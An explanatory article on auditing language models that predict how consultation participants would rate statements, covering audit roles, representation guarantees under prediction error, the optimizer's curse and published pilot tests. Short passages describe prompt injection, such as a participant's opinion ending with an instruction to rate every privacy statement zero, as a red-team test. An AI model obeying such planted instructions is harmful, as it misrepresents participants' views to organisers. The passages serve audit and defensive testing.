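# Third-party auditing of models that predict stakeholder preferences

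## What these models predict and what an outside audit would check

Some public consultations use a language model to estimate how people would rate statements they have never read. The organiser gives the model written opinions collected from the participants, then uses its estimates to help decide which statements go forward as the participants' view. A model used this way, together with its prompt and settings, is a preference-predicting model. In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor commissioned the system, and has no stake in the result, checks the estimates against what the participants really think.

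The estimates largely take the place of the votes in an ordinary consultation. Unlike voters, who know how they voted, participants may never learn what the model predicted on their behalf.

### A consultation about chatbots

In a November 2023 pilot of the method, reported in *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) asked 100 US residents how far a chatbot should adapt its answers to the person using it. Participants read background material and judged three example scenarios. They then answered four questions in their own words about the trade-offs of personalisation, the rules they would like to see, and the arguments for and against those rules. Each participant also rated six example statements on a scale from 0 to 4.

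OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote new statements and predicted how each of the 100 people would rate them. An algorithm used the predictions to choose five statements as the slate, the short list meant to represent everyone. The five statements covered privacy and data security, user control, and truthfulness.

The original participants never saw the new statements. The team showed them to a new sample of 100 US residents and matched each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement, to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 93 said their statement captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". This is a good result for the slate but provides little direct evidence about the accuracy of the predictions, because the people who rated the slate were not the people whose ratings the model had predicted.

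### Why predict a rating instead of asking for it

In an ordinary vote, the options exist before voting starts. Fish and colleagues give the example of the Brexit referendum, in which voters could not choose an intermediate arrangement, however many might have preferred one. Online platforms are somewhat more flexible. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, describe Polis, which Taiwan has used for national policymaking. Participants submit statements and vote on each other's, but the winning statement still has to be one that somebody submitted.

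Generative social choice, the approach behind the chatbot pilot, drops the fixed list and treats every well-formed statement on the topic as a candidate. If English has a million words, there are 10<sup>60</sup> strings of ten words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to rate them all, so a person or a model has to guess how people would rate the rest.

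The approach uses the model for two tasks. The first is to write a statement that enough participants in a given group would rate highly, which the technical papers call a "generative query". The second is to predict how a given participant would rate a given statement. The papers call this a "discriminative query", though "approval prediction" is a plainer name. The writing depends on the predicting, because the process drafts several candidates for each place on the slate and keeps the one with the best predicted ratings. In one side experiment, the team needed 8,000 predictions, which cost about $500.

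With 100 participants and five places, each statement should represent 20 people. The algorithm first looks for a statement whose twentieth-highest predicted rating is as high as possible, meaning one that some group of 20 would all like. It puts that statement on the slate, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and removes them from the pool. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people until the pool is empty. If the model did both jobs perfectly, the procedure would be mathematically guaranteed to represent every sufficiently large, like-minded group.

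The harm from a wrong prediction is hard to notice here. Suppose the model predicts that a participant will love a statement about privacy, when she mostly cares whether chatbots tell the truth. The algorithm counts her as satisfied and drops her before truthfulness comes up. One such mistake among 100 people hardly matters, but if the model makes it about most people who share her view, their statement may never reach the slate.

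The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system for finding common ground in small groups, uses predictions in a similar way. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model drafts a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, another predicts how each group member would rank them, and a vote-counting rule picks the winner. Group members do get to see and criticise the winner. When the system's developers removed components to test their importance, they found that this simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

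### Where an error or a choice could get in

An audit would first check the choice of model, because a larger model does not always predict better. Tessler and colleagues report that a fairly small and dated model trained on people's rankings predicted preferences better than a large state-of-the-art model without that training. They also warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to articulate their views. These errors would not cancel out across a consultation, because they would affect the same people each time.

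Predictions can also depend on the prompt. Boehmer and colleagues built two versions of the prediction step, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict the same underlying preferences, and the two sets of predictions correlated only weakly. They cannot both have been very accurate, and a reader of the finished slate could not tell which was closer to the truth.

Participants' text goes into the model's input, so a participant could also try to manipulate the model by adding an instruction to their opinion, which is known as prompt injection. The organiser may process the text before the model uses it. In the chatbot pilot, the full answers of 100 people were too long to fit into GPT-4's input at once, so the team had a language model condense them before the writing step. Anything the condensed version left out could not influence the new statements.

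The rating scale can also affect the results, though less obviously. Renumbering its levels changes little, because the algorithm depends on the order of the ratings and not on their size. But the algorithm also compares different people's ratings when it picks the 20 keenest supporters, so somebody who rarely gives top marks will tend to be picked in a later round. The wording of the labels matters too. In a later version of their work, a pilot on abortion, Fish and colleagues used seven levels from "very poorly" to "exceptionally", with only two below "moderately". They said they wanted people to distinguish between statements they broadly agreed with. Another organiser could choose the same scale to make the results sound more favourable.

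Finally, someone decides how the selection works. If the slate had ten places instead of five, a group would need 10 people to claim a place, not 20. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could adjust the vote-counting rule to amplify minority voices, and they consider it an advantage that this choice is visible. That advantage is lost if the organiser tries several rules and publishes only the most convenient result, which an outsider may not be able to tell apart from a careless choice of rule.

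### Who counts as a third party

The usual terms come from product testing and certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, sorts checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the provider of the thing being checked, even if the provider brings in an outside consultant it controls. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a purchaser, or by a body acting for them. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

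Writers on AI apply these labels less consistently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the EU, classes a developer's contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that some people would call a hired consultant a third party, while others would say the audit is not external because of who pays for it. They advise looking past the label to the arrangements, such as who selects the auditor, who pays, and what happens to the findings.

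In the chatbot pilot, the researchers' own tests were first-party checks. A check by OpenAI would be partly a supplier's check and partly a client's, because OpenAI made GPT-4, part-funded the work through a grant programme on democratic input to AI, and is the kind of company that might use the resulting guidance. A university group with no ties to either side could act as a third party, but a campaign for stricter privacy rules presumably could not, because it would have an interest in the slate's contents.

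None of this implies that the researchers did poor work, and they published the participants' full responses for others to use. The worry is that the builder of a consultation tool and the client who paid for it would both like it to have worked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has fared in other industries. Their subject is the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems, where the stakes and the commercial pressure are much greater than for consultation tools.

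An auditor also needs specific requirements to check, and under the ISO/IEC definition these must be in place before the audit begins. One requirement could be that predicted ratings fall within one level of the real ones for nine participants in ten, and as often for people over 65 as for younger people. "The model understands the participants" is too vague to check. ISO/IEC also separates verification, which concerns results already obtained, from validation, which concerns an intended future use. An auditor might verify that GPT-4 predicted opinions on chatbots well in November 2023, but would need separate evidence that a newer model will predict opinions on abortion well.

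### The tests

A held-out comparison directly measures how close the predictions come to people's real answers. The tester hides a rating that a participant has given, has the model predict it from everything else, and compares the two. Fish and colleagues did this in the chatbot pilot for each of the six example ratings from each of the 100 participants, producing 600 predictions. Such a score means little without a baseline, a simple predictor for the model to beat. The average rating of each statement is an obvious choice, since a model can score well just by predicting high ratings for popular statements, without using any information about the individual. GPT-4 wrote the six examples before any participant answered, but it wrote the slate's statements to fit the participants' views, so good predictions for the examples do not guarantee good predictions for the slate. To test the predictions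 that decided the outcome, an auditor would have to ask the original participants to rate the chosen statements, and ideally some of the rejected ones.

A perturbation test checks whether predictions depend on the right information. The tester makes a change whose correct effect is known in advance and runs the prediction again. Correcting a participant's spelling or shuffling the order of the example statements should barely change the prediction, while reversing the participant's stated view on data collection should change any prediction about a privacy statement. The test requires no new human answers, so it also works on statements that no participant has rated. However, a prediction can be stable and still wrong. A model that predicted a 3 for everybody would pass every test in which the prediction should stay the same and fail only those in which it should change.

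Red-teaming tests how far someone could deliberately push the result. With the organiser's permission, testers try to make the system misstate what people want. One might play a participant whose opinion ends with an instruction to rate every privacy statement at zero. Another might play an organiser who runs ten defensible prompts and keeps the slate they like best. Both generative social choice papers list prompt injection among the problems to address before anyone uses these systems for serious decisions. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't show that the system is secure, because the next attacker may be more skilled or patient.

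### Accuracy and legitimacy

Even if the predictions pass all of these checks, somebody could still object that the organiser should have asked the participants instead of a model, and better accuracy scores would not answer that objection. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes an effort to test how well language models predict the answers of particular demographic groups, using real answers from a survey that covers more than 70 countries. One reader replied that the organisation was normalising "a fundamentally inappropriate use of this technology".

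The objection has some merit. Election polls are often close to the result, but people don't treat them as a substitute for the vote. People also change their minds when they deliberate. Groups that used the Habermas Machine ended up less divided than they started. A prediction based on what someone wrote at the outset could describe their initial view accurately and still miss that change.

A full vote is often not a realistic alternative to predicting preferences. Tessler and colleagues observe that citizens' assemblies take a lot of time, so well-resourced groups can end up over-represented in them. A decent estimate of a busy person's opinion might be better than leaving that person out. The predictions also don't have to be final. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants have proposed, and adopting the slate only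 if those votes reveal no large group that it fails to represent. Boehmer and colleagues likewise want their system to inform decisions, not automate them. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether predictions replace a vote or only narrow the options for a later one, which is easier to defend.

An audit can establish whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether they may stand in for people. Accuracy still bears on the second question, because bad predictions would undermine most arguments for relying on them, and so might predictions that are good for some participants and poor for others. Tessler and colleagues treat equal accuracy for everyone as a condition of fairness. But even perfect predictions would not show that an organiser was entitled to skip asking people. The public may well miss this distinction. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for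 the difference between what people believe an audit guarantees and what the auditor's mandate covers. An organiser who advertises "independently audited" predictions invites that misunderstanding, unless the auditor says prominently that the check covered only accuracy.

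## How prediction errors change the result of a consultation

Part of the theory behind generative social choice covers how representative the result remains when predictions have errors of a given size. An auditor can use it to decide which errors to look for.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues judge a slate of statements by a standard they call balanced justified representation. With 100 participants and five places on the slate, any 20 people with similar enough views deserve a statement. The slate fails if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but were each assigned a statement they rate below it.

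In symbols, n is the number of participants, k is the number of places, and u<sub>i</sub>(α) is the rating that participant i would give to statement α. A matching ω gives each participant one statement from the slate, ω(i), and each statement gets n/k participants, rounded up or down. The slate satisfies the standard if there is a matching for which no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

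- |S| ≥ n/k (the group is large enough to deserve a statement)
- u<sub>i</sub>(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S (they would all rate α at θ or higher)
- u<sub>i</sub>(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S (they all rate their own statement lower than that)

The statement α can be any sentence, including one that nobody has written yet. "Balanced" refers to the equal shares in the matching. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. Without the balance requirement, a slate that gave both opinions the same space would pass, although it would make a nine-to-one split look even.

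The standard is weaker than it may sound, because the last condition has to hold for everyone in the group, so a single satisfied member prevents a violation. If exactly 20 people agree, 19 of them can end up with statements they dislike. The standard guarantees more to larger groups. In a like-minded group of 40, at least 21 members get a statement they rate at θ or higher, because any 20 who rated theirs lower would form a violating group of their own.

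### A guarantee for imperfect models

The original proof that a slate will meet this standard assumes a perfect model. Boehmer and colleagues instead allow the model to make errors within limits set by four numbers. They also give the slate a budget of B words rather than a fixed number of places. A statement α uses c(α) words of this budget, and each group controls a share equal to its share of the participants. With 100 participants, a statement that uses a fifth of the budget therefore needs the support of 20 people.

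The rating error, β, is the most that a predicted approval rating may differ from the real one, for every participant and every possible statement.

The other numbers cover the writing. The algorithm asks the model for a statement of at most x words that as many people as possible would rate at some level ℓ or higher. The model can fall short in three ways:

- γ limits the loss of supporters. If γ is 0.8 and the best possible statement would have 20 supporters, the model's statement has at least 16.
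- δ limits how much less those supporters may like it. They rate it at least ℓ − δ, where the best statement would get ℓ.
- μ allows for statements that are too short. The model has to compete only with statements of up to μx words. Boehmer and colleagues added this because GPT-4o often wrote well under the word limit.

A perfect model has β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1.

The standard therefore needs to be looser. Under the approximate version, (b, d)-representation, a group can complain only if it is at least d times the usual size and all its members are more than b levels worse off. A violation now requires |S| ≥ d × ⌈c(α)n/B⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and both u<sub>i</sub>(α) ≥ θ and u<sub>i</sub>(ω(i)) < θ − b for everyone in S.

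Under Theorem 3.2, the paper's main result, the algorithm guarantees (2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-representation. Errors in the ratings thus reduce the satisfaction a protected group can expect, while missed supporters and short statements raise the size a group needs to be protected at all. The organiser can run the algorithm without knowing β, δ, γ or μ.

With 100 participants, a statement that costs a fifth of the budget, and β = 1, δ = 0, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9, a group of 20 is entitled to the statement. But the guarantee only begins at 20/(0.8 × 0.9) = 27.8, so 28 people, and groups of 20 to 27 have no protection. Even for a group of 28, it only ensures that at least one member ends up no more than two levels worse off. If all 28 would rate the statement 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, at least one of them is sure to get a statement they would rate 4 or higher. In the like-minded group of 40, the number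 who can count on an acceptable statement falls from 21 to 13, and "acceptable" now includes statements two levels worse.

These errors are fairly small. With β = 3, the guarantee would rule out nothing, since nobody can be more than six levels worse off on a six-level scale.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Like the original algorithm, this one fills the slate one statement at a time, but it works down the rating scale. It starts at the top level and looks for a statement that the model predicts enough people would rate that highly. If it finds none, it moves down a level.

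Suppose 30 people would rate a statement about deleting chat logs a 6, and β is 1. The model may predict a 5 for each of them, so the algorithm passes over the statement when it searches for 6s. At level 5, it may first find a different statement that the model predicts one of the 30 would rate a 5, but that she would actually rate a 4. She then ends up with a 4 when a 6 was possible. She loses one level because the model's prediction for the first statement was too low, and another because its prediction for the second was too high.

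Theorem 3.3 shows that no algorithm relying on such a model can guarantee groups of the normal size anything better than 2β + δ, even if γ and μ are both 1. The proof constructs a consultation in which the model predicts the same middling rating for every participant and every statement it writes, although the real ratings are all either β higher or β lower. Every slate then scores equally well on these predictions, so the algorithm can leave out an entire group without any sign of a problem. An organiser with poor predictions therefore cannot fix the problem by changing the selection rule. Real votes on the finished slate could still reveal it, because the theorem applies only to algorithms that have no information beyond the model's answers.

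It is less clear how small a group an algorithm can protect. For a slate of five equally long statements and the values above, the algorithm guarantees protection for all groups of 1.39 times the normal size, and another theorem in the paper shows that no algorithm can do so for all groups of 1.11 times the normal size. Another algorithm may therefore be able to protect slightly smaller groups than this one does.

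An auditor also needs to know which version of the algorithm the organiser ran. Theorem 3.2 covers a slow version that tries every length from one word up to the whole budget. At each rating level, it prompts the model for statements aimed at that level and at every higher one. A faster version tries fewer lengths and aims only at the current level. If the predicted ratings are exact, the fast version is still safe against a shortage of supporters, but with rating errors it can leave every participant with a statement they give the lowest rating. Suppose it prompts the model for a statement people would rate 5, and the model writes one, but the predicted ratings are 4. Nobody counts as a supporter, so the algorithm moves to level 4 and prompts for a statement people would rate 4. The predicted ratings are then 3, and the same failure repeats down the scale. The slow version avoids this because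 at level 4 it prompts again for statements people would rate 5.

Theorem 3.2 does not cover PROSE, the working system that Boehmer and colleagues built. To save money, PROSE tried only 17 lengths on the drug-review datasets, where the budget was 160 words. Its slates may be good, but the theorem is not evidence that they are. An organiser who cites the theorem should be able to show an auditor that the code tries every length and level the proof requires.

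### Simulated consultations

Worst-case guarantees are often pessimistic, so Boehmer and colleagues also ran simulations, each with 60 participants who had random positions on five issues. A statement took a position on one or more issues and used one unit of the 15-unit budget for each issue it covered. It scored higher with a participant the closer its positions were to theirs. Because the number of possible statements was finite, the researchers could compute the correct answer to every query and then add errors of a chosen size. They ran 100 simulations for each setting.

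All versions of the algorithm did much better than the worst case that Theorem 3.2 allows for the slow one. The slow version's results were as follows:

| β and δ | γ and μ | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction at the 10th percentile | Consultations that violated the exact standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.49 | 1.51 | 0 of 100 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 4.26 | 0.98 | 45 of 100 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.44 | 0.53 | 100 of 100 |
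| 3 | 0.55 | 2.95 | 0.22 | 100 of 100 |

The second row is the most useful for an auditor. Average satisfaction fell by only 5%, but some group had a valid complaint in almost half of the consultations, and satisfaction at the tenth percentile fell by about a third. An audit that reported only the average would have missed most of this harm. The errors were also small relative to the scale, since a statement on all five issues could score from −7.5 to 12.5. An error of one point on that scale is much milder than an error of one level out of six.

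The simulations are reassuring only about rating errors that are randomly too high or too low. In the main runs, each error was a random whole number between −β and β. In a harsher set, every error was the full β in size, and the model always returned the worst statement the limits allowed. At β = 1, the slow version then violated the exact standard in 68 of 100 consultations, and the fast version in 81. Even in these runs, each rating was equally likely to be too high or too low, whereas a real model might consistently underrate statements that appeal to one group.

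*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared ways of choosing a single common-ground statement. Language models generally wrote good statements, but a model poorly tuned to the population produced significantly worse ones than an algorithm that sampled voters and existing statements. ChatGPT generated the simulated voters and their preferences, so the size of the effect may differ for real people.

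PROSE's slates for four real datasets also had violations. Boehmer and colleagues took 100 of the statements PROSE had written during each run and used a separately prompted model to check whether any would give a group grounds for complaint. Between 5% and 19% did, fewer than for any of the four simpler methods they tried.

### Average error and worst-case error

No finite test can certify β, because β limits the error for every participant and every possible statement, and an auditor can test only some of them. Any untested prediction could still have a large error. A single error above the organiser's claimed β would prove that the true value is higher. The only value an auditor could certify without reservation is the full width of the scale, which would make the guarantee meaningless.

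A low average error does not ensure that the largest error, β, is also low. In the abortion pilot, the predictions missed by 0.93 of a level on average, but this does not show that β = 1. The average would be the same if 69% of the predictions were perfect and 31% missed by three levels. β would then be 3, which would leave no guarantee on the pilot's seven-level scale.

An auditor can report a limit on how often large errors occur, such as "With 95% confidence, no more than 5% of predictions miss by more than one level." The finding applies to the kinds of participants and statements that the auditor sampled, and a larger sample can reduce that 5% limit.

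Even with a finding like this, the theorem doesn't apply, because its proof needs the limit to hold every time. If the algorithm wrongly counts one member of a group of exactly 20 as satisfied by another statement, the remaining 19 are too few to get their statement. A group of 25 could lose five members in this way and still get its statement.

An auditor should report the share of large errors separately for each group, including groups of people who share an opinion as well as the usual demographic groups.

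### Why winning statements look better than they are

Even a model that is right on average will tend to overrate the statements on the slate, because the algorithm chooses statements that the model rates highly.

In a hypothetical consultation, 60% of the participants would approve each of 20 candidate statements. The organiser sees only the predicted approval figures, which have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. That size is plausible because if a model gets a quarter of 100 people's approvals wrong, independently and as often too high as too low, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 5 points.

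The organiser picks the statement with the highest prediction. Because all 20 are equally popular, this is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the prediction overstates the winner's approval by an average of 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points. The organiser will typically report about 69% approval for a statement that 60% of people approve of.

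In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) gives the average overstatement for N equally good candidates as σm<sub>N</sub>, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m<sub>N</sub> is the average value of the largest of N standard normal draws.

| Candidates | m<sub>N</sub> | Overstatement with 5-point errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
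| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points |
| 31 | 2.06 | 10.3 points |

These are realistic numbers of candidates. In the abortion pilot, the procedure drafted nine statements for the first place on the slate. Unused drafts remained candidates for later places, so there could be as many as 31 by the fifth place.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. It doesn't require normally distributed errors or equally popular statements. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner, the statement with the highest predicted approval, with the statement that is really the most popular. The winner's predicted approval is at least as high and its real approval is no higher, so its prediction overstates approval by at least as much. If the predictions are right on average, the overstatement for the most popular statement averages zero, so the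 winner's averages zero or more.

The overstatement is largest when all candidates are equally popular, because when some really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. For three options, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, report an overstatement of 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good, 0.54 when each is one standard deviation better than the last, and 0.21 when the gaps are two standard deviations. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a mistake in the simulation. In the example with 20 statements, if real approval varied between them with a standard deviation of 5 points, the overstatement would be 6.6 points by Arbuzov's formula for unequal candidates. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be 4.2.

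The problem is worse because the same model predicts everyone's ratings. An error about a particular statement can affect all the participants at once, and adding participants won't average it out. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that language models tend to overrate short, generic statements, which would then win more often than they should. PROSE lowers the score of vague statements to compensate. Arbuzov works through a similar case in which AI judges score 20 equally good models. One judge overstates the winner by 2.09 units, and ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce that to 0.66. Ten judges with very similar tastes reduce it only to 1.07, and no number of such judges would bring it below 0.89. An error that raised every statement's prediction equally would be less harmful, because it would inflate reported approval without changing which statement wins.

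Requiring a minimum predicted score to join the slate also inflates the scores of candidates that pass, even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a candidate whose true score is one standard deviation of the prediction error below the minimum. It passes by luck about 16% of the time, and its score is then too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation is 5 points, that is almost 8 points.

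The algorithm also selects people by their predicted ratings, so some of the supporters it assigns to a statement are people whose ratings the model has overestimated. If 100 people would all give a statement the same rating, and the model's individual errors have a standard deviation of one level, the top 20 predictions will be about 1.4 levels too high on average.

The organiser may still have picked the right statement. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from the loss from choosing a worse option. Picking the option with the highest estimate can be a good way to choose, even when that estimate is misleading. With 20 equally popular statements, the organiser loses nothing by choosing any of them, but the published 69% is still wrong.

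An auditor who tests the model on randomly chosen statements would miss the larger error in the prediction for the winning statement. With 5-point errors, the predicted approval of a random statement is off by 4 points on average, and it is too low as often as it is too high. For the winner of 20 statements, the prediction is off by 9.3 points on average and is almost always too high. The auditor could accurately report the 4-point average and still mislead readers about the statements they care about.

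When the same predictions choose a statement and grade it, their errors can inflate its score. In one test, Fish and colleagues had a model write consensus statements for random groups of four participants, and compared them with statements the participants had written themselves. They scored each statement by the predicted rating of its least satisfied reader. A single draft beat all four human statements 61% of the time, and the highest-scoring of four drafts did so 79% of the time. Some of that improvement would have appeared even if the four drafts had been equally good, because the same predictions picked the best one and then scored it. When Boehmer and colleagues evaluated PROSE, they did not use its own predictions, because PROSE had chosen its statements to score well on them. They graded the slates with the other of their two GPT-4o prediction steps instead. Any preference for certain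 kinds of statements that both steps shared would still affect the grades.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and more strongly when the estimates are noisy. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities needed for this would come from. In a consultation, they could come from comparing predictions with human ratings. But an auditor who can collect human ratings of the winning statements can report those ratings instead.

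The auditor therefore needs the original participants' ratings of the winning statements. Their ratings of some rejected drafts would also let the auditor check representation directly. Fish and colleagues ran a similar check with 100 new people, who rated the abortion slate and five statements from a simpler method. They looked for the largest group in which every member rated the same alternative higher than any member rated their own statement from the slate. The largest such group had five members, well short of the 20 needed for a violation. This is encouraging, but the check covered only five alternatives. Rejected drafts with high predicted ratings would be a harder test, since they are the statements most likely to have the support of a large group.

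## How builders of public-input systems have tested their predictions

Builders of public-input systems have mostly tested their predictions on answers that participants had already given. This saves them from having to find the same people again, but it doesn't test predictions about the statements that end up on the slate. The tests also differ in difficulty, so a success rate of 84% in one can be less impressive than 77% in another.

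### Hidden ratings in two US pilots

To predict one of a participant's six example ratings in the chatbot pilot, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the person's written answers and the other five statements, each with its rating and the person's short explanation. The sixth statement came last, so a rating was the natural continuation of the text. They used the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had not trained further on human feedback, partly because it gave them a probability for each of the five possible ratings. OpenAI did not then provide these probabilities for the version with that training. Their prediction was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities.

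The team concluded that predictions were "typically within one step of the true rating". The table gives their published figures, and its last column shows what a model would score if it gave each of the five ratings a probability of 20%.

| Real rating | Average prediction | Probability within one level of the real rating | Same, for even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("not at all") | 1.5 | 56% | 40% |
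| 1 ("poorly") | 1.6 | 74% | 60% |
| 2 ("somewhat") | 2.0 | 71% | 60% |
| 3 ("mostly") | 2.5 | 79% | 60% |
| 4 ("perfectly") | 2.8 | 68% | 40% |

GPT-4 did better than uniform guessing at every rating level. But its average predictions for "not at all" and "perfectly" were less than one and a half levels apart, though the real ratings were four levels apart. The team noticed that the predictions were too close to the middle, which isn't a problem by itself because only the order of the ratings matters.

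But GPT-4's ordering was also unreliable for ratings that were close together. By a rough estimate from the published distribution of predictions, it would put a randomly chosen "perfectly" rating above a randomly chosen "not at all" rating about 93% of the time. This falls to 83% for "perfectly" and "somewhat", and to 70% for "perfectly" and "mostly", where guessing would give 50%. When a statement is popular, the algorithm has to pick the 20 keenest supporters from people who differ by a level or less, which is where the predictions are weakest. However, confusing "mostly" with "perfectly" leaves a participant only one level worse off. The more worrying errors are the 24% of "not at all" ratings for which GPT-4 predicted a 2 or higher.

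These figures also do not separate GPT-4's accuracy about each person from its accuracy about which statements were popular. That is easier to judge in the abortion pilot of August 2024, where Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict 500 held-out ratings from 100 people on a scale from 0 to 6. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 levels. Always guessing 3 would be off by an average of 1.71 levels if people used all seven levels equally often, and by less if their ratings clustered around the middle.

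GPT-4o put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. It was right for 87.4% of pairs from the same person and 83.3% of pairs in which two people rated the same statement. The 83.3% is the most informative figure because a baseline that predicts each statement's average rating would give both people the same prediction, so it would do no better than chance at identifying which of them liked the statement more. GPT-4o must therefore have used information about the individuals, and the algorithm needs this ability to pick a statement's supporters.

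On abortion, however, a model may need little information about a person to score well. Suppose the participants form two equally large camps, and a model can identify only which camp each person is in. It will order every pair from opposite camps correctly and guess on pairs from the same camp. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, it scores 75%. An auditor could check for this by scoring the model only on pairs from the same camp. On a less divisive topic, GPT-4o's score might well have been lower.

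The model, the topic and the scale all changed between the two pilots, so it is hard to say whether the predictions improved. Both models are also well out of date, so the results show only what the method could do in 2023 and 2024. An organiser using a current model would need new results.

### New people's ratings of the slate

The team relied on new people's ratings to test the statements on the slate. Of the 93 satisfied people in the chatbot pilot, 75 said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly". Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher than their own. A group of 20 with a valid complaint was unlikely, because only 25 people had given their own statement less than the top rating.

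Seven of the 100 were less satisfied. Four did not trust chatbot companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the advantages of using all the available data outweighed the risks.

The team also read the original participants' answers and labelled the main themes by hand, to compare the slate with the views it was meant to represent without relying on GPT-4's judgement. Sixty-one people mentioned privacy or data security, 38 mentioned user control, and 72 mentioned at least one of the two. Four of the five statements were about these topics, and the fifth was about truthfulness. Forty-eight people mentioned truthfulness, but only 16 of them mentioned neither privacy nor control.

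These numbers fit the slate fairly well. But people can mention a topic without caring most about it, so some of the 32 who raised truthfulness alongside privacy or control might have preferred a second statement on truthfulness. The researchers presumably also knew what the slate contained when they did the labelling.

In the abortion pilot, 84 of 100 new people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the algorithm's slate, the top two of seven levels. The team also had GPT-4o write a slate from a single plain prompt, a useful baseline for the whole procedure, and 78 people gave that slate one of the top two ratings. Whether the gap of six is more than luck depends on how many people liked only one of the two slates. If six people liked only the algorithm's slate and nobody liked only the plain one, chance would produce such a lopsided result about 3% of the time. If the numbers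 were 12 and 6, it would do so about 24% of the time.

High scores like these are also easier to reach than they look, because each person has to like only one of five statements. If each person had a 30% chance of liking each statement, independently of the others, 83% of people would like at least one. Having to match 20 people to each statement would lower this figure somewhat, but an organiser could still get a high score with rather poor approval predictions.

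### Votes on Polis

Polis suits held-out tests well because participants vote on each other's comments, so a tester can hide some of the votes and have a model predict them. Small and colleagues, who included Polis developers, experimented with vote prediction in a 2023 paper on the opportunities and risks of language models for the platform.

Boehmer and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They took the 51 people who had upvoted at least five of other people's comments and downvoted at least five, and randomly picked five upvoted and five downvoted comments for each person. GPT-4o then used each person's written views to estimate how much they would approve of those ten comments. For 84% of people, the average estimate was higher for the upvoted comments than for the downvoted ones. Because the sample was small, the confidence interval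 is wide, from 72.5% to 92.1%.

GPT-4o's success rate was 84%, and guessing would give 50%, so it clearly learned something from what people wrote. But the test compared average estimates for five upvoted and five downvoted comments, which is easier than comparing single estimates because some of the errors cancel out. Suppose that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that the gap between upvoted and downvoted comments is the same for everyone. The difference between two averages of five then has a standard deviation of √(2/5), or 0.63, so an 84% success rate implies a gap of about 0.63. The difference between two single estimates has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the same gap gives a success rate of only about 67%. The algorithm relies on single predictions, so 67% is closer to the relevant success rate.

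The test also covered only 2.5% of the 2,031 users in the dataset, and they were among the most active voters. GPT-4o may do worse for people who participate less, especially if they also write less. The theorem on rating error requires measuring errors in rating levels, which this test cannot do because an upvote does not show how much somebody likes a comment.

The three sets of drug reviews included no votes, so the researchers instead withheld the score out of ten that each reviewer had given the drug. PROSE mostly assigned people with similar scores to the same statement, although it sometimes grouped middling reviewers with very positive or very negative ones. This is mildly encouraging, but a reviewer's overall verdict is probably the easiest thing to infer from a review.

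### When the same model does the grading

The researchers say the ideal test of PROSE's slates would have been ratings from the people behind the four datasets, but they considered this infeasible, so they graded the slates with a second GPT-4o prompt. PROSE's own prompts produce one score for how far the person agrees with a statement and another for how much of the person's detail it includes. The grading prompt has the model summarise the person's view, list what the statement leaves out and what it contradicts, and only then choose a score from 1 to 6.

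Both versions were right for 43 of the 51 people in the Bowling Green test. Boehmer and colleagues take them to be relatively independent, because the correlation between their results was only 0.13. Their mistakes, however, overlapped more than those of independent predictors should:

| | Grading prompt right | Grading prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PROSE's prompts right | 39 people | 4 people |
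| PROSE's prompts wrong | 4 people | 4 people |

If two independent predictors each fail on 8 of 51 people, they will both fail on about 1.3 of the same people on average (8 × 8 / 51). Here both versions failed on 4, and chance would produce an overlap that large only about 1.5% of the time. The low correlation is consistent with this overlap because it compares how widely the two versions separated a person's upvoted and downvoted comments, while the table shows only whether each got the direction right.

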